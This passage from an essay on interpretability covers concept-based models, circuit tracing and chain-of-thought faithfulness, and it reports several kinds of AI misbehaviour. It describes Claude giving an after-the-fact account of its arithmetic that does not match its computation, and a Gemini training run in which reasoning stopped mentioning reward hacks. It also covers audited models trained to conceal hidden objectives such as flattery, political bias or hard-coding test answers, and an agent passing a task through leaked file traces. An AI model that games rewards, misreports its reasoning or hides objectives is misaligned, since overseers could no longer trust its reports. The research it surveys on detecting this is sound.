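Barbiero and colleagues examined how many of Steerling-8B's named concepts a prediction depends on. Their measure considers tiny changes to the input. Some directions of change affect the prediction, and some affect the concepts. The measure is

1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / r,

where the columns of Q_f are r perpendicular directions that together cover every change affecting the prediction, and the columns of Q_c do the same for the concepts. If the prediction responds to two such directions and the concepts cover only one of them, the result is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A result of 0 means that the prediction cannot change, at least locally, unless some concept changes too.

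They started with the most active concepts and gradually added more. With about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the named ones, the measure fell below 0.1. They concluded that next-word predictions depend almost entirely on these 500.

This conclusion needs two qualifications. Barbiero and colleagues left the 101,000 unnamed concepts out of the calculation, so the result does not describe the whole model as it normally runs. The measure also does not show whether those 500 concepts are special. Any 500 sufficiently different readings of a hidden state might cover most of the ways it can change, whatever their names, just as almost any two independent measurements determine a position on a map. Comparing the most active concepts with 500 chosen at random would show whether this is the explanation, but Barbiero and colleagues report no such comparison.

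Even if the result holds, 500 concepts are too many for a person to take in, as the researchers acknowledge. They also switched off all but the 16 most active concepts, so that the prediction depended only on those. This made the model predict worse, and they do not recommend the method for practical use.

### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues describe the commonly assumed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as "an artefact of model design". Their main evidence comes from very small language models, with 4 to 10 million parameters, that they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. They compared concept-based models, which used 623 concepts, with an ordinary language model.

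The researchers measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. They also measured how much changing a concept affected the prediction.

| Concept-based model | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| No residual | More than ten times the ordinary model's | Used as the standard |
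| Unrestricted residual | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | About a third of the standard |
| Design like Steerling-8B's | Within a small factor of the ordinary model's | Weakest of the four |
| Isolated residual | Lowest of the four | About two thirds of the standard |

The figure for the Steerling-like design is not fully comparable, because the researchers had to change its concepts differently, through the early layers of the network.

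The isolated residual is their own proposal. They train the concept part to predict as well as it can by itself, and they train the residual to correct the concept part's errors without altering it. Suppose the concept part gives the next word "dog" a score of 1.2 and the residual adds 0.9. If a user switches the residual off, the score returns to 1.2, which is what the concept part would have given if it had been trained without a residual. The training also encourages concepts to have the same effect with and without the residual. If setting "animals" to 0 lowers the concept part's score by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by 0.5 too.

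The argument for this design begins with an inequality that itself describes a trade-off:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

I(Y; Z) is the amount of information the input Z carries about the correct answer Y. The concepts C are computed from Z, so they cannot carry more information about Y than Z does. The prediction Ŷ is computed from C, so it cannot carry more than C does. If a vocabulary of concepts omits something relevant, every model limited to that vocabulary loses it, and designers can make up for the loss only by adding a part outside the vocabulary.

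But a model with such a part no longer satisfies concept dependence, since its predictions can change while all the concepts stay the same. Barbiero and colleagues credit their design with both concept dependence and the full power of an ordinary network, but it has concept dependence only when the residual is off, and then it lacks that power. With the residual off, its perplexity was about as bad as that of the model built without one. The accurate predictions therefore come from a model that breaks one of the theory's premises.

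The abstract also overstates the new language models' accuracy. It describes them as matching ordinary ones, but in the results section a residual closes only most of the gap. The model with the isolated residual also had about 43% more parameters than the ordinary one.

The claim is more convincing for tasks that a short vocabulary covers. To decide whether a digit is odd or even, a model needs only the concept "number", so a bottleneck without any residual can lose no accuracy as long as it recognises the number correctly. By contrast, almost any detail of a text can matter for predicting the next word. Even for this task, using concepts need not reduce performance much, provided that the model keeps its unnamed parts. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance came within about 10% of that of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

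Isolating the residual also helps users who need to keep it. They can compare the full model's answer with the answer from the concepts alone. If both are "dog", the named concepts were enough to produce that answer. If the answers differ, something unnamed changed the result. An ordinary network does not allow this comparison. The design therefore reduces the interpretability trade-off, without removing it, and lets users see when the named concepts are not enough.

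### An accurate name for the wrong quantity

A model can avoid leakage, do without a residual and still fail its user. Suppose a hospital predicts complications after hip surgery from three variables in a patient's record:

risk score = 0.05 × (age − 60) + 0.5 × diabetes + 0.8 × heart disease

Age is in years, and the other two variables are 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. One patient is 82 and walks several kilometres a day. Another is 68, has lost a lot of weight and cannot get up from a chair without help. Neither has diabetes or heart disease, so their scores are 1.1 and 0.4.

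The doctor understands "age" perfectly, and the word has the same meaning in the model. The score depends only on the three named variables, through a sum anyone can follow, so the model satisfies all three premises. But the doctor wants to know how frail each patient is, meaning how little strength they have in reserve to recover from an operation. Age may serve as a rough substitute across many patients, because older people are frailer on average, though the older of these two patients is the less frail.

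The model is transparent, but it is unhelpful because it does not receive the notes about walking and weight. A digit model that does not record the digit's own colour has the same problem.

Suppose instead that the model estimates age from a chest X-ray and overestimates it for frail people. It estimates that the 68-year-old is 79. The model then contains information about frailty, but under the name "age". The doctor could recover some of it by comparing the estimate with the date of birth, but wouldn't know to do so from the name. The model is semantically opaque to this doctor. The name is also inaccurate, so it misleads a colleague who just wants the patient's age.

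De Felice and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that predicts lung cancer from "cough" and "smoker". Both names are accurate, and both variables raise the prediction. A patient who wants to reduce their risk could conclude that coughing less would help, although coughing is only a symptom. De Felice and colleagues therefore arrange the concepts in a graph of causes and effects. This helps when the model has the right concepts and lacks only the relations between them. It would not help the surgeon, because no arrangement of age, diabetes and heart disease provides a measure of frailty.

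The three premises do not detect the problem because they cover the user's vocabulary and capacity but not the user's purpose. Barbiero and colleagues say it is unclear whether their premises are complete. A further premise could require the shared vocabulary to include the concepts the user's question is about. Checking it would require asking the doctor what the prediction is for, as well as examining the model.

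Once the hospital knows that the doctor needs a measure of frailty, it could try the method that worked for redness. The doctor would rank some past patients from robust to frail, and engineers would check whether the X-ray model's internal representations rank new patients correctly. The examples would have to include robust 85-year-olds and frail 60-year-olds, or the new scale might just measure age again.

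## When the steps of reasoning cannot be interpreted

The hospital's risk score used the wrong variables for the doctor, but the doctor could follow how age and illness led to the result. Inferential opacity occurs when every variable in a model has a clear meaning, but the user still cannot tell how one bears on another.

### Rules and arithmetic

Suppose a rule-based system for the factory's pumps starts from three sentences: "Pump 2 is hot", "Pump 2 is leaking" and "Every hot and leaking pump is unsafe". It applies the rule to pump 2 and gets "If pump 2 is hot and leaking, it is unsafe". It then joins the two facts into "Pump 2 is hot and leaking" and concludes "Pump 2 is unsafe".

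Once somebody has said what the words stand for, each line is true or false. Each step also preserves truth, meaning any interpretation that makes the earlier lines true makes the new line true. So if pump 2 turns out to be safe, the engineer knows that at least one of the three starting sentences is false and can check them one at a time.

The concept-based pump monitor reached its recommendation by arithmetic instead. It doubled the overheating score of 0.9 to get 1.8, added 0.15 for the leak to get 1.95, and so on. These steps also preserve truth, but only about numbers. 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 whatever happens to the pump, and 1.95 is not a claim about the pump that an inspector could check. The recommendation can be wrong even when all three scores are right and the arithmetic is correct.

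This sum is short enough that the engineer can still put its weights into words and judge whether a point of overheating should count twice as much as a point of bearing wear. In a network with hidden neurons, the influence of one score usually depends on the others, so no fixed comparison like this holds in general.

Whether a user can interpret the steps of reasoning depends mainly on whether the intermediate results and operations correspond to anything in the user's own way of reasoning about the subject. Numerical steps can meet this condition. A physicist who multiplies a heater's power by its running time gets the energy it used, and every part of that calculation means something. Rules, meanwhile, can fail to preserve truth ("hot pumps usually break down within a month") or can overload the reader, as one of the rules for noughts and crosses did.

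### Temperature, stress and wear

In their 2026 paper on time series (measurements taken one after another), De Felice and colleagues turn this idea into formal conditions. In their example, a network predicts equipment failure from temperature readings. The engineer who uses it thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature is above a critical threshold), thermal stress (accumulated exposure to high temperatures) and the wear this stress causes.

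Suppose the threshold is 80 degrees and the hourly readings are 70, 85, 95 and 90. The machine overheated in the last three hours. If stress is the sum of the hourly degrees above the threshold, it is 0 + 5 + 15 + 10 = 30 degree-hours. If every 10 degree-hours use up 1% of a bearing's life, the wear is 3%.

The conditions on variables distinguish two types of concept. Overheating is *instantaneous*, a snapshot of the machine up to now. Thermal stress is *dynamic*, because the engineer also wants to forecast it. Let x≤t be the readings up to time t. The model's variables U and Z align with the engineer's concepts Cᵁ and Cᶻ if, at every time t,

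P(Uₜ = Cᵁₜ | x≤t) = 1 and P(Zₜ₊₁ = Cᶻₜ₊₁ | x≤t) = 1.

Given the readings so far, the model's value for overheating must equal the engineer's, and the model's next value for thermal stress must equal the engineer's next value.

The condition on the next value rules out a kind of error that only models with a time dimension can make. Suppose a model correctly computes the stress as 30 but then wrongly subtracts a tenth of its current value in every cool hour that follows. The value falls to 27, then 24.3, and after ten hours to about 10, while the accumulated exposure is still 30, so the name "thermal stress" is no longer accurate. De Felice and colleagues warn that alignment can decay exponentially in this way, and they propose training such models with an extra penalty for wrong values at later times.

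A model that counts in degree-minutes would fail a test of exact equality, so the definition allows a translation, in this case division by 60. The condition also requires that the readings so far determine the concept's next value. The stress an hour from now depends on a temperature that nobody has measured yet, so the condition can hold for the engineer's forecast of the stress but not, in general, for the stress the machine will actually undergo.

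### Which relations does the user accept?

A model can meet both conditions and still combine its variables in a way that nobody can follow. De Felice and colleagues therefore add a condition on *mechanisms*, the relations between variables. They write a mechanism as P(V_out | V_in), the probability of each value of an output variable given the input variables. Each user h has a set M⁽ʰ⁾ of relations that they accept. The mechanism is aligned if

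P(V_out | V_in) ∈ M⁽ʰ⁾.

The set may contain a single physical law, or every relation with some general property, such as "more stress never means less wear". Users with different knowledge will have different sets, so the same mechanism can be aligned for one engineer but not another.

A user can accept a relation without understanding it. For example, a network with thousands of weights can satisfy "more stress never means less wear", yet the engineer may be unable to say how much wear a given stress causes. To capture inferential opacity, the set of relations must exclude both those the user believes to be false and those the user cannot follow.

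The set can also exclude a true relationship. Suppose moderate warmth thins the oil in a certain machine and slightly reduces wear. A model that has learned this violates the engineer's condition, even though the engineer would benefit from knowing it. De Felice and colleagues present their definitions as necessary conditions for interpretability, not a full theory, which seems right.

Because the conditions on variables and mechanisms are independent, a model can meet one and fail the other. In one of the paper's two mixed cases, the model represents temperature, thermal stress and wear accurately, but a dense neural network connects them. The engineer can read off a stress of 30 and a wear of 3% without knowing how the stress led to the wear.

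Experiments can reduce this opacity. The engineer can set the stress to 10, 20 and 40, record the wear each time, and draw a curve. That curve may be enough if there is only one input. But six inputs at ten levels each give a million combinations, and the effect of any one input may depend on the other five.

The other mixed case is a linear rule over variables the engineer cannot interpret. Suppose a model has two such variables. Every hour, the first becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.2 times the second, and the second halves. If they start at 1 and 2, they are 1.3 and 1 after an hour. The engineer can calculate the values for any later hour and can prove that both approach zero, but can't tell whether the variable that halves represents heat, pressure or nothing physical.

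Some researchers consider a model interpretable if its calculations are this simple. De Felice and colleagues reply that simple mechanisms are enough only if the user already reasons with the model's variables. If the variable that halves were the difference between the machine's temperature and the room's, the same rule would be a familiar description of cooling.

De Felice and colleagues acknowledge that restricting a model to acceptable mechanisms can severely limit what it can express, and they leave the remedy to future research. Many designers will therefore keep the dense network and try to interpret its steps after training. De Felice and colleagues are sceptical of this approach because the explanation comes from a second model, and nothing guarantees that the patterns it finds are the ones the original uses.

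### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Two companion studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, show how much such an interpretation can explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of tasks.

The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using 30 million features. For a given prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of each later one. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. To find out what the features do when the model adds numbers, they recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature, for example, responds whenever the first number ends in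 6 and the second in 9.

To add 36 and 59, the model calculates along several paths at once. On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". On another, features for the rough size of the numbers activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". Another path has intermediate precision. Near the end, the paths combine to give 95.

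This interprets the steps as well as the parts. If "near 92" means "between 87 and 97", then 95 is the only number that is near 92 and ends in 5, so the last step preserves truth, just as the step about the unsafe pump did. If this reading is right, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten when the estimate of the size is off by more than about five, which researchers could test.

The researchers checked the paths by changing activations in Claude itself, which partly answers the worry about second models. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the answer became 98, as expected if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But when they reversed "ends in 9", the answer was 91, although 6 plus 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments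 are better evidence for separate size and last-digit paths than for any detailed account of how the model computes the last digit.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like a sum, such as the reference list of an academic article, just before the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as their interpretation implies. The model therefore takes the step labelled "adds a 6 and a 9" in very different settings. It is not known how the model recognises that a reference list calls for addition, or how it identifies which numbers to add.

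### The schoolbook explanation

The researchers also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. When the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but it developed its own method of adding during training, without anyone describing that method. The explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so a reader without access to the model's features would have no reason to doubt it.

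Both methods use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. They differ in the tens, where the model relies on an estimate of the sum's size and the schoolbook method carries a 1. The experiments directly support the claim that the model uses an estimate. It is harder to establish that the model never carries, because the trace is incomplete and the part the researchers did not explain could include a carrying step.

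### What the traces leave out

A large part of the original model's computation remains unexplained. The replacement network does not reproduce the model exactly, so the researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. For a smaller test model, the best replacement network predicted the same next word or word piece as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts.

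The method also takes as given the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one position in a text to another. The traces can show that information about the 6 reached the equals sign, but not why the model moved it there. This is like knowing which sentences a rule-based system combined without knowing why it picked them.

Even after the researchers remove the weak connections, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The account with a few paths is a summary people wrote after studying such a graph. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

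Some steps in a model's reasoning correspond closely to an expert's. In one test, Claude was told that a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and it had to name one more symptom to ask about. It suggested disturbed vision. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, but the symptoms activated features for it, and those features led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude asked instead about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis it had represented.

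A doctor can judge whether this step is medically sound. In a less clear-cut case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which was a good question. Features for a blocked heart artery contributed to this suggestion, but the researchers could not see clearly which of the man's symptoms had activated them, so part of the reasoning had no interpretation.

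### Does written reasoning supply the interpretation?

Tracing a single answer takes experts and special tools. Reading what the model writes is easier, and many recent models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning that leads up to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers but finds that the passage is not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

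Claude's account of carrying the 1 came after the answer, so the account could not have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it gets to the tens, the later calculation can use the written 1, so the sentence may be a real step in the reasoning. But the model still produces each word through a calculation inside the network, which the text does not describe. At best, written reasoning shows how one sentence leads to the next.

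Barbiero and colleagues tested how much predictions depend on such text. They repeatedly asked the language model Qwen2.5 for a prediction and a chain of thought, then applied the measure they also used for Steerling-8B, with the explanation in place of the concepts. The scores were consistently above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means full dependence on the explanation and 1 means none. They conclude that the prediction relies largely on information outside the explanation, and that a chain of thought alone does not make a model interpretable.

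The result is weaker than it sounds because the measure counts directions of change without regard to how much each one matters. Suppose ten independent changes can affect the scores of the possible next words, and the explanation covers only one of them. The measure then equals 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, even if that one change affects the prediction far more than the other nine combined. An explanation that gives the main reason but omits the details would therefore score badly.

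The measure also covers only tiny changes to the input. A person who doubts an explanation wants to know what would happen if a whole sentence were different, and a model could be very sensitive to that change even if it is insensitive to tiny ones. The test is good evidence that Qwen2.5's explanations omit much of what can influence its predictions, but it does not show that they misstate the main reason or that the model makes its predictions without using what it has written.

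### Shortcuts that the text no longer mentions

Training can change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

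Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was improving.

If the number of shortcuts increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Roughly, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. By this estimate, hacking-related words declined much more steeply than disclosed shortcuts. The reasoning still revealed nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end, so it was less informative than before but still useful.

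The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, although there were only two runs. The test is also a coarse measure of inferential opacity because it checks only whether the text mentions one kind of step. A passage could mention a shortcut and still misdescribe everything else that led to the answer.

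The gap between text and behaviour may also depend on how well a model can control what it writes. Cheng reports that Gemini models, including weaker ones, have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models. The more freely a model can vary its reasoning while giving the same answer, the less a reader can infer from the reasoning about how the model reached that answer.

A user can treat a model's written reasoning as a hypothesis about how it reached its answer, and test it. Suppose a language model forecasts a machine failure and writes that the thermal stress has reached 30 degree-hours. The engineer can change the 30 to 10 in the text and let the model continue. If the model then predicts a lower risk of failure, the sentence probably affected the original forecast. If the forecast stays the same, the sentence may have had no effect, or the model may have recalculated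 the stress from the temperature readings. To find out which, the engineer would have to change the readings as well, or look inside the network.

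## How limited access to a level of description prevents interpretation

An engineer who wants to look inside a network needs its weights and also has to find the relevant ones among them. According to Facchini and Termine, a user who cannot do this may be unable to interpret the model, so access opacity can cause semantic opacity. They give this claim only a few sentences. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

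1. To interpret a level of description, a user must be able to locate its elements and know what each one does.
2. Secrecy, a lack of skill or the model's complexity can make this impossible.
3. A model is semantically opaque to a user who cannot interpret the levels that matter for their purpose.
4. So limited access to a level can cause semantic opacity.

Step 1 is too strong because the operator of the rented pump monitor could interpret its scores from the manual alone. Limited access prevents interpretation only if the user cannot learn the meaning from another source.

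### Causing without being necessary or sufficient

Facchini and Termine also hold that access opacity is neither necessary nor sufficient for semantic opacity. The receptionist's card was semantically opaque despite full access, while the pump monitor had clear scores despite very little access. Access opacity can still cause semantic opacity, just as a power cut can make a room dark. A failed bulb can also make the room dark, and a room with a window stays light during a power cut at noon.

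It is harder to show that missing access prevents an interpretation. Facchini and Termine list a lack of background knowledge and limited cognitive resources among the causes of both kinds of opacity, so a single shortcoming could produce both. A schoolteacher who has never programmed cannot find the "colour" variable in a model's files, and would not understand colour coordinates if someone pointed them out. Since access would not help this teacher interpret the model, the lack of access is not what prevents the interpretation.

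One way to test whether limited access is preventing interpretation is to imagine restoring access and changing nothing else. If a company publishes a secret program whose variables have clear names, engineers who know the programming language can interpret it at once, so secrecy was the obstacle. Missing skill can also limit access. An operator who knows all about bearings may not know how to open the monitor's data file, which contains a column called "bearing temperature", but can interpret the column once a colleague opens the file. Size can limit access too. A doctor would recognise many of Steerling-8B's 33,732 concept names, but could hardly find the right one without a search function.

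Facchini and Termine also count a model's format, meaning the type of its elements and how they are related, as part of its complexity. Format supports the causal claim less well, because for neuron 12 of the digit network, format prevents interpretation without first limiting access.

Having a copy of the weights is also not enough for access in this sense, because the user must be able to work out what the weights do. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read the weights of much smaller models and predict their outputs. Its performance did not rise above 45% when it had to chain several operations in one pass. Since the model had received all the weights, the paper concludes that the obstacle was combining the steps.

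### Twenty-eight columns without names

A public dataset of credit-card payments shows how secrecy can make even a simple model semantically opaque. *creditcard* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) covers 284,807 payments that European cardholders made over two days in September 2013, 492 of them fraudulent. Apart from the fraud label, only the amount and the number of seconds since the first payment are in their original form. The other 28 columns are named V1 to V28. The researchers say that, for confidentiality reasons, they "cannot provide the original features" or more background about the data.

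They produced the 28 columns with principal component analysis, which replaces a table's columns with weighted mixtures of them. Suppose the bank records how many purchases a cardholder made in the past hour and how far the shop is from the cardholder's home, both rescaled so that the average is 0. (These columns are invented, since the real ones are secret.) A payment with the values 2 and 1 might become

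V1 = (0.6 × 2) + (0.8 × 1) = 2

V2 = (−0.8 × 2) + (0.6 × 1) = −1

Anyone who knows the four weights can reverse the mixing. For example, the number for recent purchases is (0.6 × 2) + (−0.8 × −1) = 2. Facchini and Termine observe that transformations of training data are usually irreversible. The public, who have neither the weights nor the original names, cannot reverse this one, but a bank that kept the weights and all the mixtures could.

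Now suppose an analyst trains a short decision tree on the public data and gets these rules, which are also invented:

- If V14 is −5 or higher, accept the payment.
- If V14 is below −5 and V4 is above 2, block it.
- If V14 is below −5 and V4 is 2 or lower, block it only if the amount is above 100.

The tree blocks a payment of 12 with a V14 of −7 and a V4 of 3. The analyst can check this by hand and see that the payment would have gone through with a V14 of −4. But the analyst cannot tell the cardholder what was suspicious about the payment, because only the test on the amount has a known meaning.

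Simple trees can detect much of the fraud in these data. Accepting every payment would produce 492 errors. Based on the error rates on the dataset's page, a tree with a single question makes 386 errors and a larger tree makes 152. The unnamed columns therefore contain information about fraud that the analyst can use without knowing what the columns measure.

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) calls this dataset the most widely used for its purpose and confirms that only the time, the amount and the fraud label are directly interpretable. *Credit card fraud detection* (2022) states that the transformed columns yield no semantic information at all. That is slightly too strong, because an analyst could check whether a transformed column rises with the amount, though such a correlation would only hint at what the bank measured.

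The 2022 paper applied the same transformation to a second dataset, about credit-card customers in Taiwan, to make it match the first. The original columns in the Taiwanese data included payment history and credit limits. The paper used this transformation because earlier work had found that it loses little of the information in the data. The transformation removed the meaning of the columns but kept most of what a classifier needs, which fits Facchini and Termine's distinction between the semantic and structural aspects of information.

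A bank employee who has the original columns can train a new tree on them. Its tests might be "more than five purchases in the past hour" and "more than 1,000 km from home", which the employee can explain to the cardholder. An employee who has to use the analyst's tree, but has the weights, can rewrite "V14 is below −5" in terms of the original columns. The result is a weighted sum of several dozen quantities, which may be as hard to name as the 0.8 in the loan network. Secrecy is therefore only part of the reason V14 is hard to interpret.

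The example also widens Facchini and Termine's claim that limited access to the learned model can cause semantic opacity. Here the analyst has complete access to the learned model, but the tree is semantically opaque because the analyst lacks access to the training sample.

### What a user loses

Researchers who study audits usually describe access by what the auditor has. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), an investigator with white-box access has the weights, the training data and a record of how the developers trained the model. Grey-box access covers material such as logs and the instructions given to the model, but not the weights or training data. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour that an outsider can observe.

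These categories are too coarse to predict what a user can interpret. An investigator with every weight but no column names may understand less than one with good documentation and no weights. It is more useful to ask what exactly is missing:

| Missing | What the user may be unable to interpret | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Names of inputs or outputs | Every test or hidden part whose meaning depends on them | A key to the names; sometimes general knowledge of the subject |
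| Training data | What a part learned to respond to, and whether it relies on a false clue, such as the snow behind wolves | The user's own examples; statistics stored in the model |
| Weights | How one part affects another, and so the steps of reasoning | Experiments with inputs and predictions |
| Intermediate activations | When a hidden part is active, and so any label that rests on such examples | The weights, if the user can run the model; documented scores |
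| Documentation | The units, codes and exceptions behind a familiar name | People who worked on the system; reconstruction from the program |

A variable's name can look clear and still mislead readers who lack its documentation. One variable in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) records whether a brain scan showed a visible infarct, an area of tissue killed by the stroke. According to the coding notes, 0 means either that the scan showed no infarct or that the patient never had a scan. Without the notes, a user would naturally assume the first meaning, and a doctor could mistake an effect of not being scanned for an effect of having a clear scan.

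Users can lose access to a level of description even when nobody withholds it. Mann and colleagues describe businesses that still depend on programs written in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, although the programmers who understand it are retiring. Facchini and Termine give another example: after a system has learned in an open environment such as the web, it is practically impossible to tell which data influenced it.

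Sometimes the user can recover part of what is missing. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of a network that recognises 12 breeds of pet. Astra had to adapt the network to photographs with missing colour values, without seeing any photographs. One layer stored how much each of its 96 filters' outputs had varied over the training pictures. Astra turned these numbers into 96 equations, worked out how neighbouring colour values vary together, and used this to estimate the missing ones. It succeeded in 49 of 50 cases. The weights had preserved a statistical summary of the training pictures, though not the pictures themselves.

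### Auditing games

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people with different levels of access could discover a language model's objective. They had trained the model to seek high rewards without doing what its trainers intended, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

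This is weak evidence about access because, with only four teams, a difference in skill, method or luck could easily explain why one failed. The experiment is also hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer cannot take part again.

Finding a model's objective is also different from interpreting its parts. A team could discover the objective by asking the right questions without interpreting a single neuron, or could correctly label hundreds of features without finding the one that reveals the objective.

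Sheshadri and colleagues made the comparison repeatable by replacing the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated a model and then submitted up to ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

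With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many texts, the model under investigation continued them, and the agent read the results.

Tools that use the model's activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing.

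In one case, the agent had a directly relevant interpreted feature but still did not find the behaviour of the model it was investigating. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. To find the cheating, it needed a good hypothesis as well as the feature's label. A more capable agent might make better use of the same features, so these results do not set a limit on what internal access can offer.

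In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), internal access helped an agent work out what a model's specialised training was for. The agent received information about how the training had changed the model's activations. It identified the broad aim in 91% of cases, far more often than agents that could only question the model. The standard was generous, since a grade of 2 out of 5 counted as success. But in one case the agent discovered that a model had learned a preference for cats without asking it any questions.

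The two results are compatible. To see what training changed, an investigator needs the model from before that training as well as the finished one, and none of the tools in AuditBench compared the two. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that specialised training may change only a small and easily readable part of a model. The comparison could work less well for behaviour that developed gradually over the whole of training.

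### Do the weights add anything?

The agents in these studies differed in both their tools and their access, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of access to the weights. Liu and Yang trained small networks, with up to 38,401 weights, to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted an artificial relationship in some of the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. GPT-6 Astra then had to describe each network using a calculation tool, which gave access to the weights in some runs and returned only predictions in others.

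Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 without. It also examined a network whose training data left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as can happen when families take dying patients home. It found the affected group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without.

When Astra had the weights but no calculation tool, it did much worse on larger networks. With 3,457 weights and the standard instructions, it found a planted interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. As in *Weight Oracles*, the difficulty was carrying out the calculation.

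But every prompt included a description of the inputs, so the experiment shows that weights add little when a user already has the inputs' names and unlimited predictions. It does not test what happens when the names are missing, as in the fraud data.

To keep Astra from relying on medical knowledge, Liu and Yang invented ten laboratory values, *l*₁ to *l*₁₀. Astra could correctly report that the risk rises when *l*₃ passes 6, but a doctor could not say what this means for a patient. By contrast, "women farmers over 65" consists of ordinary words, so a doctor who reads that the network predicts too few deaths in this group can ask how hospitals recorded those deaths.

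### All the weights but no names

Open models are a test of whether access to a model's weights is enough to interpret it. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but there is no list of its neurons' meanings for the developers to share.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani tested a case in which the meanings existed. They shuffled the outputs of a network that recognises 12 breeds of pet and asked Astra which output stood for which breed. Astra had all the weights, but when it was given the names of only three outputs or none, it succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts.

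Astra relied mostly on the idea that similar-looking breeds should have outputs with similar weights. Similar weights can show that two outputs belong to a pair of similar breeds, but not which output belongs to which breed. The sentence about the pump had the same problem, since it was also true of three employees.

In an early version of the task, its makers accidentally left traces in the files that made the names recoverable. Astra passed four of five attempts by exploiting these traces. After the makers removed them, it passed none of five.

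The tasks overall show a similar pattern. Astra passed all 448 tasks for which the weights alone determined the answer, but only 514 of the 742 (69%) for which the answer depended on data it had not seen. A more capable user can evidently get more out of the same weights, even without the unseen data. On 15 especially difficult tasks with unseen photographs, Astra passed one, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14. The researchers picked these tasks because the older model did badly on them, which exaggerates the improvement.

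This probably works because people know a lot about what cats and dogs look like and can compare the weights with that knowledge. Outsiders have much less information about the fraud columns. They do not know which quantities the bank recorded, so even a very capable analyst could only guess what V14 combines.

### When a higher level is enough

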